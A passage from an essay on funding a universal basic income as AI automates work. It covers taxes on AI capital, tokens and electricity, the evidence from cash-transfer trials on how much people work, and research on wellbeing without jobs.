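If the owners buy $5 of every $100 of output and reinvest the rest, a 100% sales tax lets everyone else buy a total of just $5 worth of goods. Raising that total to $11 would take a 220% tax.

At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare it to a tree that society can harvest now or leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. The tax applies to the capital itself as well as that year's growth, so if $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the tax takes $4.80, or 24% of the growth. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the best rate with the same growth is about 11%, which takes nearly two-thirds of the growth. The model assumes that the AI system in charge of the capital reinvests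 the same proportion however high the tax is, so these rates may be too high if owners can respond to the tax.

### Profits, investment income and wealth

The normal return on an investment is the minimum that persuades people to make it. Economists call any profit above this a rent, and it can come from a monopoly or from owning something that nobody can reproduce. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but if it taxes the normal return, people will invest in fewer machines.

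Rents are hard to tell apart from normal returns. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $10 billion. Nine fail and one earns $100 billion. The winner seems to have a rent of $90 billion, but the ten companies together have only broken even. If the state took most of the winner's profit and gave the losers nothing, few investors would try again. Existing company taxes partly exempt the normal return by letting firms deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax meant to raise revenue from AI capital would have to drop this exemption.

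Owners of capital personally pay the taxes on dividends, interest and capital gains. But investors usually owe tax on a rising share price only when they sell, so they can put it off for decades by borrowing against their shares instead. Korinek and Lockwood see these taxes as a supplement to a consumption tax when evasion or administrative costs limit what it can raise.

Owners owe a wealth tax every year, whether or not they sell the asset. A 2% tax on an asset that earns 5% a year takes 40% of the income. If the asset earns 20%, the same tax takes only 10% of the income, although the asset's price would probably rise too and increase the tax bill. Officials also have to value assets that are rarely sold, such as shares in a private AI start-up.

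### Land, machines, tokens and electricity

Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land, but its value is hard to separate from that of the buildings on it. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. Even if the state took a full 5% of GDP, it could pay each American only about $4,700 a year. The share going to natural resources could rise if machines made almost everything else abundant. Korinek and Lockwood say that owners of radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets may also collect rents.

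Tax authorities can find robots and chips more easily than profits, but a robot tax would need a definition that settles whether, for example, a dishwasher counts. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing machines that businesses use while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because fewer machines would leave less output to share. They would tax a household's robot cleaning service, but not the robots in a factory. A government that wants to slow automation may regard having fewer machines as an advantage.

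Governments could also sell permits. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction the right to build them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, so they would have less opportunity to hide the income later. The plan requires the countries to agree on the cap.

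*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes several American proposals to tax AI use. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban wants a charge per token (a unit of text or data), and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo wants a 10% surcharge on token fees. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue from their models. A 3% levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise less than $9 per American.

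A fixed tax per token would also quickly become outdated. The writer Dave Friedman points out that companies could reduce the tax by dividing text into fewer, larger tokens, and that prices per token have been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but if the price fell to 5 cents a year later, the same tax would be twenty times the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final customers, as with value-added taxes, so a hospital or a software company would not pay tax on the AI it uses in its work.

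Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from any tax on AI services to fade in the long run, because nearly all income in their model eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots. Even a very high tax on software would then raise little. Wossnig instead assumes that competition drives the return on robots and chips towards zero, while the company that owns the best AI model keeps charging a large markup. The right tax therefore depends on whether hardware or leading models stay scarce, which nobody knows yet. The contrast is less sharp in practice because the price of an AI service also covers the chips it runs on, so a percentage tax on the full price would also fall on some hardware income.

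Electricity is the easiest of these to measure, because utilities already meter it. According to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a meter cannot separate the electricity used for AI from that used for a data centre's other work, and companies may move computing to places with lower taxes. The tax would also raise little money per person. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would more than double a typical industrial price, would have raised about $52 per American that year. Even if usage grew tenfold, an energy tax would raise too little to replace wages and would be better suited to paying for power lines.

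### How capable AI would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how capable AI must become before taxes on the income it generates could fund a UBI. The benchmark is a payment worth 11% of GDP, roughly $12,000 for each American adult in 2024. The required capability is

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{b}{\Theta(1-c)\,\bar\alpha^{\,1-\rho}A^{\rho}\bar\kappa^{\rho}}\right)^{\sigma}$$

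| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the US |
|---|---|---|
| *γ\** | AI's required productivity on automatable tasks, compared with automation before AI | The result |
| *b* | Cost of the payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| *Θ* | Public capture: the share of AI-generated capital income that the state obtains | 0.145 |
| *c* | Share of that income that goes on operating and compliance costs | 0.60 |
| *ᾱ* | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
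| *A* | General productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |
| *κ̄* | Capital stock divided by a year's output | 3.3 |
| *σ* | How easily one kind of task can replace another | 0.66 |
| *ρ* | (*σ* − 1)/*σ* | −0.52 |

The three terms after Θ(1 − *c*) multiply to 0.14, which is capital's share of income in the model before AI improves. The state gets 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, which is 5.8% of capital income, or 0.8% of GDP. The payment costs about 13.5 times as much, and 13.5 to the power of 0.66 is 5.6, so AI would have to make automation 5.6 times as productive. Other plausible costs and elasticities give a threshold of roughly 5 to 7 times. If the state captured 33% instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to about 3.2.

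A smaller payment has a lower threshold. For a payment of 5% of GDP, the threshold is the original one multiplied by (5/11)<sup>0.66</sup>, a factor of about 0.6. As a check, the last column of the table shows the share of national income that capital would have to receive under Nayebi's budget equation.

| Cost of the payment | Public capture | Required AI productivity | Required capital share |
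|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

The first row is impossible because capital cannot receive more than all of the income. With Nayebi's values, capital receives everything when *γ* reaches about 3.6. No amount of AI progress in this model would therefore pay for the larger UBI at today's public capture. The state would have to capture at least 27.5% even if wages disappeared. This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that raising public capture from low to moderate matters a great deal, but the figure of 5.6 should not serve as a target for AI developers.

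Nayebi's 60% figure for operating costs may be too high. It is based on estimates of OpenAI's margins, but much of what an AI company spends is income for chip makers and cloud companies, which the state can also tax. If no costs were deducted, the share the state captures today would be enough once capital received 76% of income. But Nayebi also assumes that all the captured money is available for the new payment, which is optimistic because governments already spend their company taxes on other things.

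Nayebi holds the share of automatable tasks and the saving rate fixed, and assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work and that higher taxes don't drive investment away. These simplifications are reasonable for a stress test, but the way *γ* enters the equation for output is a more serious problem. Raising *γ* increases capital's share but reduces what the same workers and machines produce, whereas a productivity gain would increase it. The thresholds are therefore a better measure of how far income must shift towards capital than of how good AI must be.

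### Thin taxes and growing debts

Wossnig's simulation follows 2,000 households for 600 periods while machines take over up to 95% of tasks. It tracks every payment, so whatever a household or government spends, someone else receives. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at 0.63. An income tax of 30% that funds a UBI reduces it only to 0.58, whereas a 2% wealth tax reduces it to 0.15.

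This comparison favours the wealth tax because the Gini here measures what people own. A grant that a family spends on rent and food improves its life without adding to its wealth. The simulated wealth tax also works unusually smoothly, because the state takes part of it in shares, at their accounting value, without selling anything or depressing prices. The state gradually becomes a large shareholder. Wossnig accepts that the estimated effect is an upper bound.

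Governments that promise a universal income on the basis of a 15% income tax go bankrupt in the simulation. They also have running costs of 10% of output, so they borrow in every period and then borrow more to pay the interest. The interest rate is 2%, which gives

$$\text{next year's debt} = 1.02 \times \text{this year's debt} + \text{deficit before interest}$$

If an economy has stopped growing and its government runs a deficit of 5% of GDP before interest, borrowing at 2%, its debt will exceed four times GDP after 50 years. Interest alone will then cost 8.5% of GDP a year, more than the original deficit. If the economy grew faster than the 2% interest rate, the debt would eventually stabilize relative to GDP, though perhaps at a level that no lender would accept.

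By the end of the simulation, these governments owe about 420 times annual output per person. In reality, lenders would refuse to continue and the government would cut the grant long before then, so this figure is not a forecast. The governments with a 30% income tax or a wealth tax stay solvent and build up savings. In Wossnig's sensitivity test, the simulated public finances depend almost entirely on how easily capital can replace labour, so the point at which a tax raises too little money is very uncertain.

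### When the money can leave

In the same simulation, rich households can move wealth abroad. Each percentage point of wealth tax eventually sends about 2% of household wealth offshore, so a 2% tax loses about 4% of its base. Under-reporting at that tax rate shrinks the declared base by only about another 1.5%. These estimated losses are probably too low. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years.

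Companies can move profits to low-tax countries without moving anything else. Suppose an AI company's British subsidiary makes £100 million before paying a £90 million licence fee for the AI model to a sister company in a low-tax country. Britain can tax only the remaining £10 million. In Wossnig's model of a country that imports its AI, such fees amount to 13% of output, and the ordinary company tax collects almost none of this. A 15% robot tax raises 1.5% of output, a 10% levy on AI companies' local business raises 3.7%, and a 30% tax on the licence fees as they leave the country raises 4.0%. The robot tax and the levy together raise 5.2%, less than half the cost of Nayebi's larger payment.

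AI companies could not avoid the levy by moving their data centres abroad, because it depends on where they do business. But they could still change where they record the income from that business. When Wossnig accounts for this, revenue from a combined set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output as the owner becomes more mobile.

Competition between governments adds to the problem. If two countries each host $100 billion of AI profits and tax them at 30%, each collects $30 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20% and attracts $80 billion of the other's profits, it collects $36 billion and the other collects $6 billion. The other then has good reason to match the cut, which would leave each collecting $20 billion if the profits split evenly again. Both would collect more if they agreed to stay at 30%.

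In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. A follow-up deal in January 2026 exempted American companies from much of the tax, which weakens it as a tax on AI because many of the leading AI companies are American.

Countries could instead use a formula to divide up a company's profit for tax. If a company made a fifth of its sales in Britain, Britain would tax a fifth of its worldwide profit, wherever the company recorded it. The company could avoid the tax only by giving up its British customers. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar idea for universal basic capital, in which companies contribute shares according to their domestic sales.

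A country could adopt such a rule alone, but it would risk retaliation and might tax profits that another country also taxes. Wossnig says the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital companies' revenue, after which Canada repealed its tax and India dropped its levy. A large market such as the European Union would have more bargaining power because AI companies would lose far more by leaving it. Countries with few customers and no AI companies of their own have much less.

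## Do people stop working when their income is guaranteed?

A basic income costs the state more than the payments if recipients work less, because they pay less tax. In the main studies, most people kept working. Several found no clear change in how much people worked, and the most detailed American trial found that hours fell by about 5%. None of them tested a permanent income that people could live on, paid to a whole country.

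| Study | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax experiments, 1968–82 | Low-income families, nearly 9,000 including controls | From about half the poverty line to well above it, shrinking as earnings rose | Mostly 3 or 5 years | Husbands worked about 2 weeks less a year, wives and single mothers about 3 |
| OpenResearch, US, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40; 2,000 controls | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1.4 hours less a week; share employed down 3.9 points |
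| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month in place of unemployment benefit | 2 years | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, within chance |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 adults aged 21–40 living alone; 1,580 controls | €1,200 a month | 3 years | Employment unchanged; 1.3 hours less a week, within chance |
| Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About 75 US cents a day | 12 years; results after about 2 | Total hours unchanged; less wage work, more self-employment |
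| Alaska, since 1982 | Every resident | Around $2,000 a year, but it varies | No end date | Employment unchanged; part-time work up 1.8 points |
| Swedish lottery players | Winners of all incomes | Mostly lump sums | Once | Yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize |
| US lottery players | Winners, mostly better off than the trial participants | Mostly lump sums | Once | Earnings fell by about 50 cents per extra dollar of yearly income |

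### Two trials that seem to disagree

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2025) analyses a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund. In the trial, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month and 2,000 others received $50. Participants' household incomes had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger grant added roughly 40%.

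Recipients worked about 1.4 hours less a week than the control group and had about $1,800 a year less in individual income, excluding the grant. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each extra dollar of grant, household income from other sources fell by about 29 cents.

Most recipients probably didn't change their hours much. If four people in 100 give up a 40-hour job and the other 96 keep their hours, the average falls by 1.6 hours. The actual result was close to this, with the share employed falling by 3.9 points. The grant seems to have led a few people to leave their main job or take longer to find a new one, rather than leading everyone to work slightly less. Recipients' average spell without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months.

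The 3.9-point figure combines surveys, which showed a fall of 2.2 points, with employers' reports to the state, which showed a fall of 6.6. The employers' reports leave out gig work and self-employment, but Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that recipients had moved into either.

The German trial doesn't contradict the American one, despite its reputation for showing the opposite. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment among people who received €1,200 a month, but recipients worked 1.3 hours less a week than the control group, almost exactly the American figure. The trial had only 107 recipients, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more. The estimate for employment has a margin of error of about five points either way, which includes the American fall of 3.9. The trial does rule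 out people leaving work in very large numbers.

Bernhard and colleagues also estimate that the state lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5% of the grant. The range of uncertainty around this estimate includes zero too. If the same percentage held for a whole country, a basic income that paid out €100 billion would cost €107.5 billion.

Dozens of smaller American pilots add less evidence than their number suggests. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials with published employment results, in which the share employed rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the thirty had at least 500 recipients. A trial with 100 recipients and 100 controls, about 60% of them employed, has a margin of error of around 14 percentage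 points, so by itself it could easily miss a four-point fall in employment.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, based partly on a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60% of programmes. The group favours such payments, and its review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. A rise among recipients can also be misleading without a control group. In the German trial, recipients' hours rose by 1.4 a week, but the control group's rose by 2.8.

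### Why the results differ

Extra money gives people a reason to work less, because they need the wages less. A rule that withdraws the money as earnings rise gives them a second reason, because each hour of work adds less to their income. The studies combine these two effects in different ways.

The American experiments of 1968 to 1982 tested negative income taxes, which guarantee a minimum income and reduce the payment as earnings rise. In a 1985 summary, the economist Philip Robins estimated that husbands cut their work by about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Wives worked far fewer hours than husbands to begin with, so their cut was much larger in percentage terms. But the data were poor. Vivalt and colleagues list errors in the random assignment, people dropping out and families misreporting their income. Families who hid some earnings received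 larger payments, so the experiments may have overstated how much people cut back.

Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month instead of a benefit worth about the same after tax, and let them keep it if they found work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) report in *Removing Welfare Traps* that someone who took a job at €2,000 a month would gain on average about €1,150 after taxes and lost benefits, compared with €690 under the old rules. Yet in the first year recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but a benefit reform in January 2018 affected the two groups differently, so the basic income may not have caused the difference.

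Many of the Finnish recipients had been out of work for a long time or had little education, and Verho and colleagues suspect that they could not get the jobs for which the incentive was largest. Recipients no longer had to look for work, but they kept using employment services at a high rate, probably because some programmes paid a supplement. The trial is good evidence that removing job-search rules does little harm. It provides much less evidence about whether extra money makes people quit, because recipients had no extra money until they found a job.

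The effect also depends on how well off people are. In the American trial, people above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than those below it, and US lottery studies also found larger reductions among richer people. In very poor places, a lack of money may keep people from working as they would like. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) studied Kenyan villages where the charity GiveDirectly had promised every adult 12 years of payments. Villagers worked fewer hours for wages on farms and slightly more in their own businesses, mostly small shops, so their total hours hardly changed.

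Small payments generally have small effects. Vivalt and colleagues mention an American trial that gave low-income new mothers $333 a month and found no effect on their employment. Another trial gave people in Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month for nine months and also found no significant effect. But the size of the payment doesn't explain everything, since households in Compton, California, reduced their earnings moderately when they received an average of $450 a month.

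Alaska's dividend is small too. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the average at about $3,900 per household, which is hardly enough to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people wanted to work less, but that residents' spending created enough jobs to offset this. Employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

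### Whether it matters that the payments end

In standard economic theory, people spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives. The American recipients got $950 a month more than the control group for three years, or $34,200 in all. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a typical 30-year-old who followed the theory would use only about $95 a month during the trial, on spending or time off work, and save the rest. If recipients had behaved this way, researchers could learn almost nothing from a three-year trial about how people would respond to a lifelong income.

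Recipients used nearly all the money as it arrived, and their savings hardly grew. A temporary grant may therefore be a better guide to a permanent one than the theory implies.

The measured drop in work is still probably smaller than a permanent income would cause. Someone who leaves a good job during a three-year grant may struggle to get the job back afterwards, and a permanent income would make that less of a worry. The effect on work in the American trial grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the last payments approached and recipients looked harder for jobs. In the Seattle and Denver experiments of the 1970s, husbands promised five years of payments cut their hours considerably more than those promised three.

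Lottery winners can live on their winnings for much longer. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. Guido Imbens and colleagues studied a small group of Massachusetts players and found a fall of about 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, who used US tax records, found a fall of about 50 cents per dollar. Part of this gap arises because researchers seldom observe winners' spending and have to guess how much of a prize they use each year.

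A grant of $12,000 a year would reduce earnings by about $1,300 at the lower American rate and $6,000 at the higher one, or 3% and 15% for someone who earns $40,000. The OpenResearch estimate of 16 cents per dollar for individual recipients implies a cut of about 5%. The higher rate may not apply to someone on a low wage, because lottery players may not be typical and most of those in the US tax records were better off than the people in the trials.

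### What people did with the time

American recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, according to diaries they kept on a phone app. They also spent a little more time travelling and managing their finances. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. German recipients spent more time with friends and slept more, according to *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a review from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity. One of the two economists who wrote the review helped run the German trial.

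Recipients did not clearly study more. Americans in their twenties may have stayed in education a little longer, and the share of Germans in training or education rose by 2.6 percentage points, but both differences could be due to chance. Relying on a three-year grant to get through a four-year degree is risky, so a permanent income might have a larger effect.

The results for businesses depend heavily on the country. American recipients became more interested in starting one and more willing to take financial risks, but the number who did so barely rose. In the Kenyan villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25% and their net revenue nearly doubled. Those villagers had few shops nearby and neighbours with new money to spend, whereas an American recipient who started printing T-shirts had to compete with online sellers.

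Supporters of basic income also expect people to hold out for better jobs. American recipients were more likely to look for work, but over three months they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs than the control group, which averaged 5.5. The jobs they got were no better on many measures of working conditions, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average pay gain of more than 60 cents an hour. This is some evidence against Widerquist's argument that an income gives people the power to refuse bad work, though refusing may achieve little when only a few applicants can afford it.

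Some uses of the money are hard to see in averages. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a California woman on a one-year grant of about $1,300 a month. She took in her mother and sister after her grandfather died, while raising a toddler and attending community college. A time diary might show little change in her hours of care, even though the grant helped house three relatives.

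None of these trials found a clear rise in creative work. Artists with grants made more art, but they had already chosen to be artists. The general trials weren't a good test of whether other people would take up art, since the average American recipient gained less than an hour and a half of free time a week, and the diaries may have counted playing the guitar as leisure. Still, no experiment has yet supported the hope that a guaranteed income would lead many people in other jobs to become artists.

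### What no trial can show

A basic income trial pays a few people and leaves everyone else's wages, taxes and habits almost unchanged. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* makes this point about targeted payments in general. Alaska gets so much attention because it pays a dividend to nearly all its residents. But Alaskans don't pay a new tax to fund the dividend, so it doesn't show how such a tax would affect work.

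A national UBI would usually need a new tax on earnings. The Finnish experiment left income tax unchanged, and VATT, which evaluated the experiment, says in *The Finnish basic income experiment* that no realistic nationwide policy could improve work incentives as much. With a new 30% tax, an hour's work at $20 would bring in $14. As in the negative income tax experiments, people who gain from the scheme would have two reasons to work less, because they would have more income and would keep less of each extra dollar they earned.

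People who lose money from the scheme would have a reason to work more, because they have less income, and a reason to work less, because tax takes more of what they earn for each extra hour. If richer people respond more strongly to changes in income, as Vivalt and colleagues found within their sample, losing income could make them add more work than the grant makes poorer people give up. The tax would work against this increase, and an experiment that only hands out money can't measure the effect of either the tax or the lost income.

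If many people cut their hours at once, employers would have to raise wages to fill jobs, and the higher pay would bring some workers back. The Kenyan study measured part of this effect because it covered whole villages. Wages rose, and workers from outside seem to have taken the farm jobs that villagers left. If every village in Kenya had received the payments, fewer outsiders would have been willing to take those jobs.

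Norms about work are the hardest part to predict. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more, and to think worse of people who don't work, than the control group did, but these recipients lived among people who mostly had to work. Free time is more fun when friends have it too, so each person who works less makes working less a little more attractive to others. Children who grow up with a guaranteed income might also see jobs differently from adults who first receive one at 30, but no trial has run long enough to find out.

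Most of these gaps suggest that a permanent, tax-funded income would reduce work by more than the 5% in the American trial. Rising wages are the main reason the reduction might be smaller. A country that introduced such an income would be wise to budget for some reduction in work. But the evidence gives no reason to expect most people to quit, at least while wages are much higher than the grant.

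### When it matters

The less an economy depends on human work, the less a fall in work matters. In the earlier example, average income was $40,000 per adult, three-quarters of it from wages, and a 30% tax funded a grant of $12,000. The table shows the tax rate needed to keep the grant at $12,000 if people work less and income from property stays the same.

| Share of income from wages | If people work 5% less | If people work 20% less |
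|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31.2% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

When wages make up most of the economy, a 20% fall in work forces a tax rise that may discourage work further, but the same fall is barely noticeable when wages make up only a tenth. If machines did all the useful work, it would make no economic difference whether a grant made people lazy.

Even before that point, a person who leaves a job may not reduce output if others are waiting to take it. If ten displaced warehouse workers apply for one vacancy and one decides to live on the grant instead, the other nine have a better chance of getting the job.

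The danger from people quitting is greatest while machines can do much of the work but still need people for the rest. Suppose a town has 900 machines that do all the planning for home-care visits, and 100 carers who each make one visit an hour. If five carers quit, the town loses five of its 100 hourly visits, however many machines it owns. Once the machines can provide care as well, people and machines share both tasks, and each adds half a visit an hour. If five people quit then, the town loses only 2.5 of its 500 hourly visits. Until machines can provide care, a grant large enough to replace a lost office salary would also go to the carers, and some of them would probably leave. Higher pay could bring replacements, but a displaced accountant may not want to become a nurse, and one who does will need several years of training.

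## Can people live well without jobs?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. People could then share the little remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Keynes thought most people would want about that much work to be content, even if they didn't need the money.

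Keynes also dreaded this future. People had struggled to survive for so long that he feared a general "nervous breakdown" once the struggle was over. He offered only thin evidence, pointing to the bored wives of well-off men and to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had made a mess of their free time. He also quoted a charwoman's epitaph in which she looks forward to a heaven where others do the singing. Keynes commented that life there would be tolerable only for the singers, and that few people can sing.

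Keynes was right about how much output would grow. British output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). But men's working week, averaged over the whole year including holidays, fell only from 48 hours to about 35. Crafts suggests that people still work more than fifteen hours a week partly because they have to save for a long retirement. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect 169,000 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life. By 2011 this had risen to 268,000, and more than two-thirds of the increase came in retirement, so pensioners are the best available test of Keynes's fears.

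### The village that lost its factory

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in 1929. By the winter of 1931–32, when a research team arrived, three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment payments. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes people who had more free time than ever and did less with it. Library loans had fallen by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. The theatre club still put on plays, but its manager had to push the actors to take part.

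The researchers also watched the main street from a hidden window. Of 33 men they timed, 18 walked at only two miles an hour, compared with 4 of 17 women. Most of the men no longer wore a watch. One man, asked to record what he did each hour, filled part of his morning with "In the meantime midday comes around." The women were busy with housework, yet many missed the factory. One said the day she went back would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

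Poverty explains some of this. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while those classed as apathetic had 19. Some of the most energetic villagers had also moved away. The researchers were socialists, and *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. But many socialists expected unemployment to make workers rebel, so the team had little reason to invent apathy.

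### What a job supplies

Marie Jahoda, one of the Marienthal researchers, later argued that a job provides five things besides money. It structures the day and week, brings regular contact with people outside the family, makes workers part of a shared purpose, gives them status, and keeps them active. Jahoda thought hobbies and volunteering could provide some of this, but usually too little or too irregularly.

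*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combines 106 studies of this theory. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people fall short of employed people, in standard deviations. A shortfall of 0.94 in status means about 83% of employed people report more status than the average unemployed person. The last column shows how strongly each item predicts mental health when the others stay the same.

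| What a job supplies | Shortfall among the unemployed | Shortfall among the retired | Weight in predicting mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | None clear | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | None clear | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Retired people have much less social contact and activity than workers, but both predict mental health only weakly, and retired people keep most of their status and have enough money. Multiplying each shortfall by how strongly it predicts mental health gives a rough estimate that unemployed people would score 0.46 standard deviations below workers on mental health, and retired people only 0.19 below. Lost money accounts for just under a third of the gap for unemployed people. These are correlations, and some people lose jobs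 or friends because they are already depressed, so the true effects may be smaller.

Homemakers did not differ clearly from employed people on any item. Paul and colleagues suggest that this is because many homemakers are on parental leave and still feel attached to a job. That may be part of the reason, but small children also impose a timetable and need looking after, whether or not the parent has a job to return to.

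### Paying people with and without work

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated work from pay in a trial in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One group got a part-time job walking around their part of the camp and tallying what their neighbours were doing. Another got the same money for answering a weekly survey, and a control group got only a small fee.

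After two months, the workers scored 0.21 higher than the control group on an index that included depression, stress and self-worth. The cash group scored 0.06 higher, which could be chance. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The job seems to have helped mainly by making people feel more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the company of other people or the public purpose of the work mattered.

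These refugees had fled mass killings, could not legally work and reported spending about eight waking hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle, so the job may have helped them more than it would help most people. The Irish artists who felt less anxious and depressed on a guaranteed income already had work they cared about.

The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week. That fits a British study by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019), who followed more than 70,000 adults. People who went from no job to working eight hours a week or less had better mental health, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. Keynes's fifteen hours a week may be more work than people need for their mental health.

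In 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed people in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that participants' wellbeing improved beyond their finances, but their physical health did not improve. The trial compared having a job with being unemployed, so it can't show whether a generous income without the stigma of unemployment would have done as well.

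### Retiring from unemployment

People who retire straight from unemployment provide a test of how stigma affects well-being, because their days hardly change but nobody expects them to look for work any more. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed about 700 long-term unemployed Germans into retirement. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 10. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, it stayed at 7.2.

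The unemployed group's income rose by about 6% on retirement, which could explain part of the gain. After allowing for income, health and other changes, men with no earlier long spell of unemployment still gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from jobs. Women with no earlier long spell showed no clear gain. *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a VoxEU article by the same economists, concludes that most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment comes from lost identity. That seems too strong for women, but the results for men suggest that failing to meet other people's expectations harms unemployed men.

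Those expectations can change. Hetschko and colleagues cite research showing that unemployment reduces life satisfaction less in British regions where more people are out of work, and in Swiss communities with a weaker work ethic. If machines put most people out of work, unemployment might carry little shame. Marienthal is a reason not to rely on this, since nearly everyone there lost their job together and many still sank into apathy, though they were also very poor.

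Pensioners have usually worked for decades and can feel that they have earned their rest, unlike a 25-year-old whom no employer has ever wanted. Hetschko and colleagues also studied only retired people who did not intend to work again. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* cites evidence that people who retire against their will tend to be lonelier and less satisfied. Automation would make many people stop working before they wanted to, so the experience of the happiest pensioners probably overstates how well people would live without jobs.

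### Where the time goes

Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis (2013) used American time diaries from before and during the Great Recession to study how people spent the hours they no longer worked. Of every ten lost working hours, about three went to housework, shopping and similar tasks, about five went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and well under one went to looking for a job. Americans over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day.

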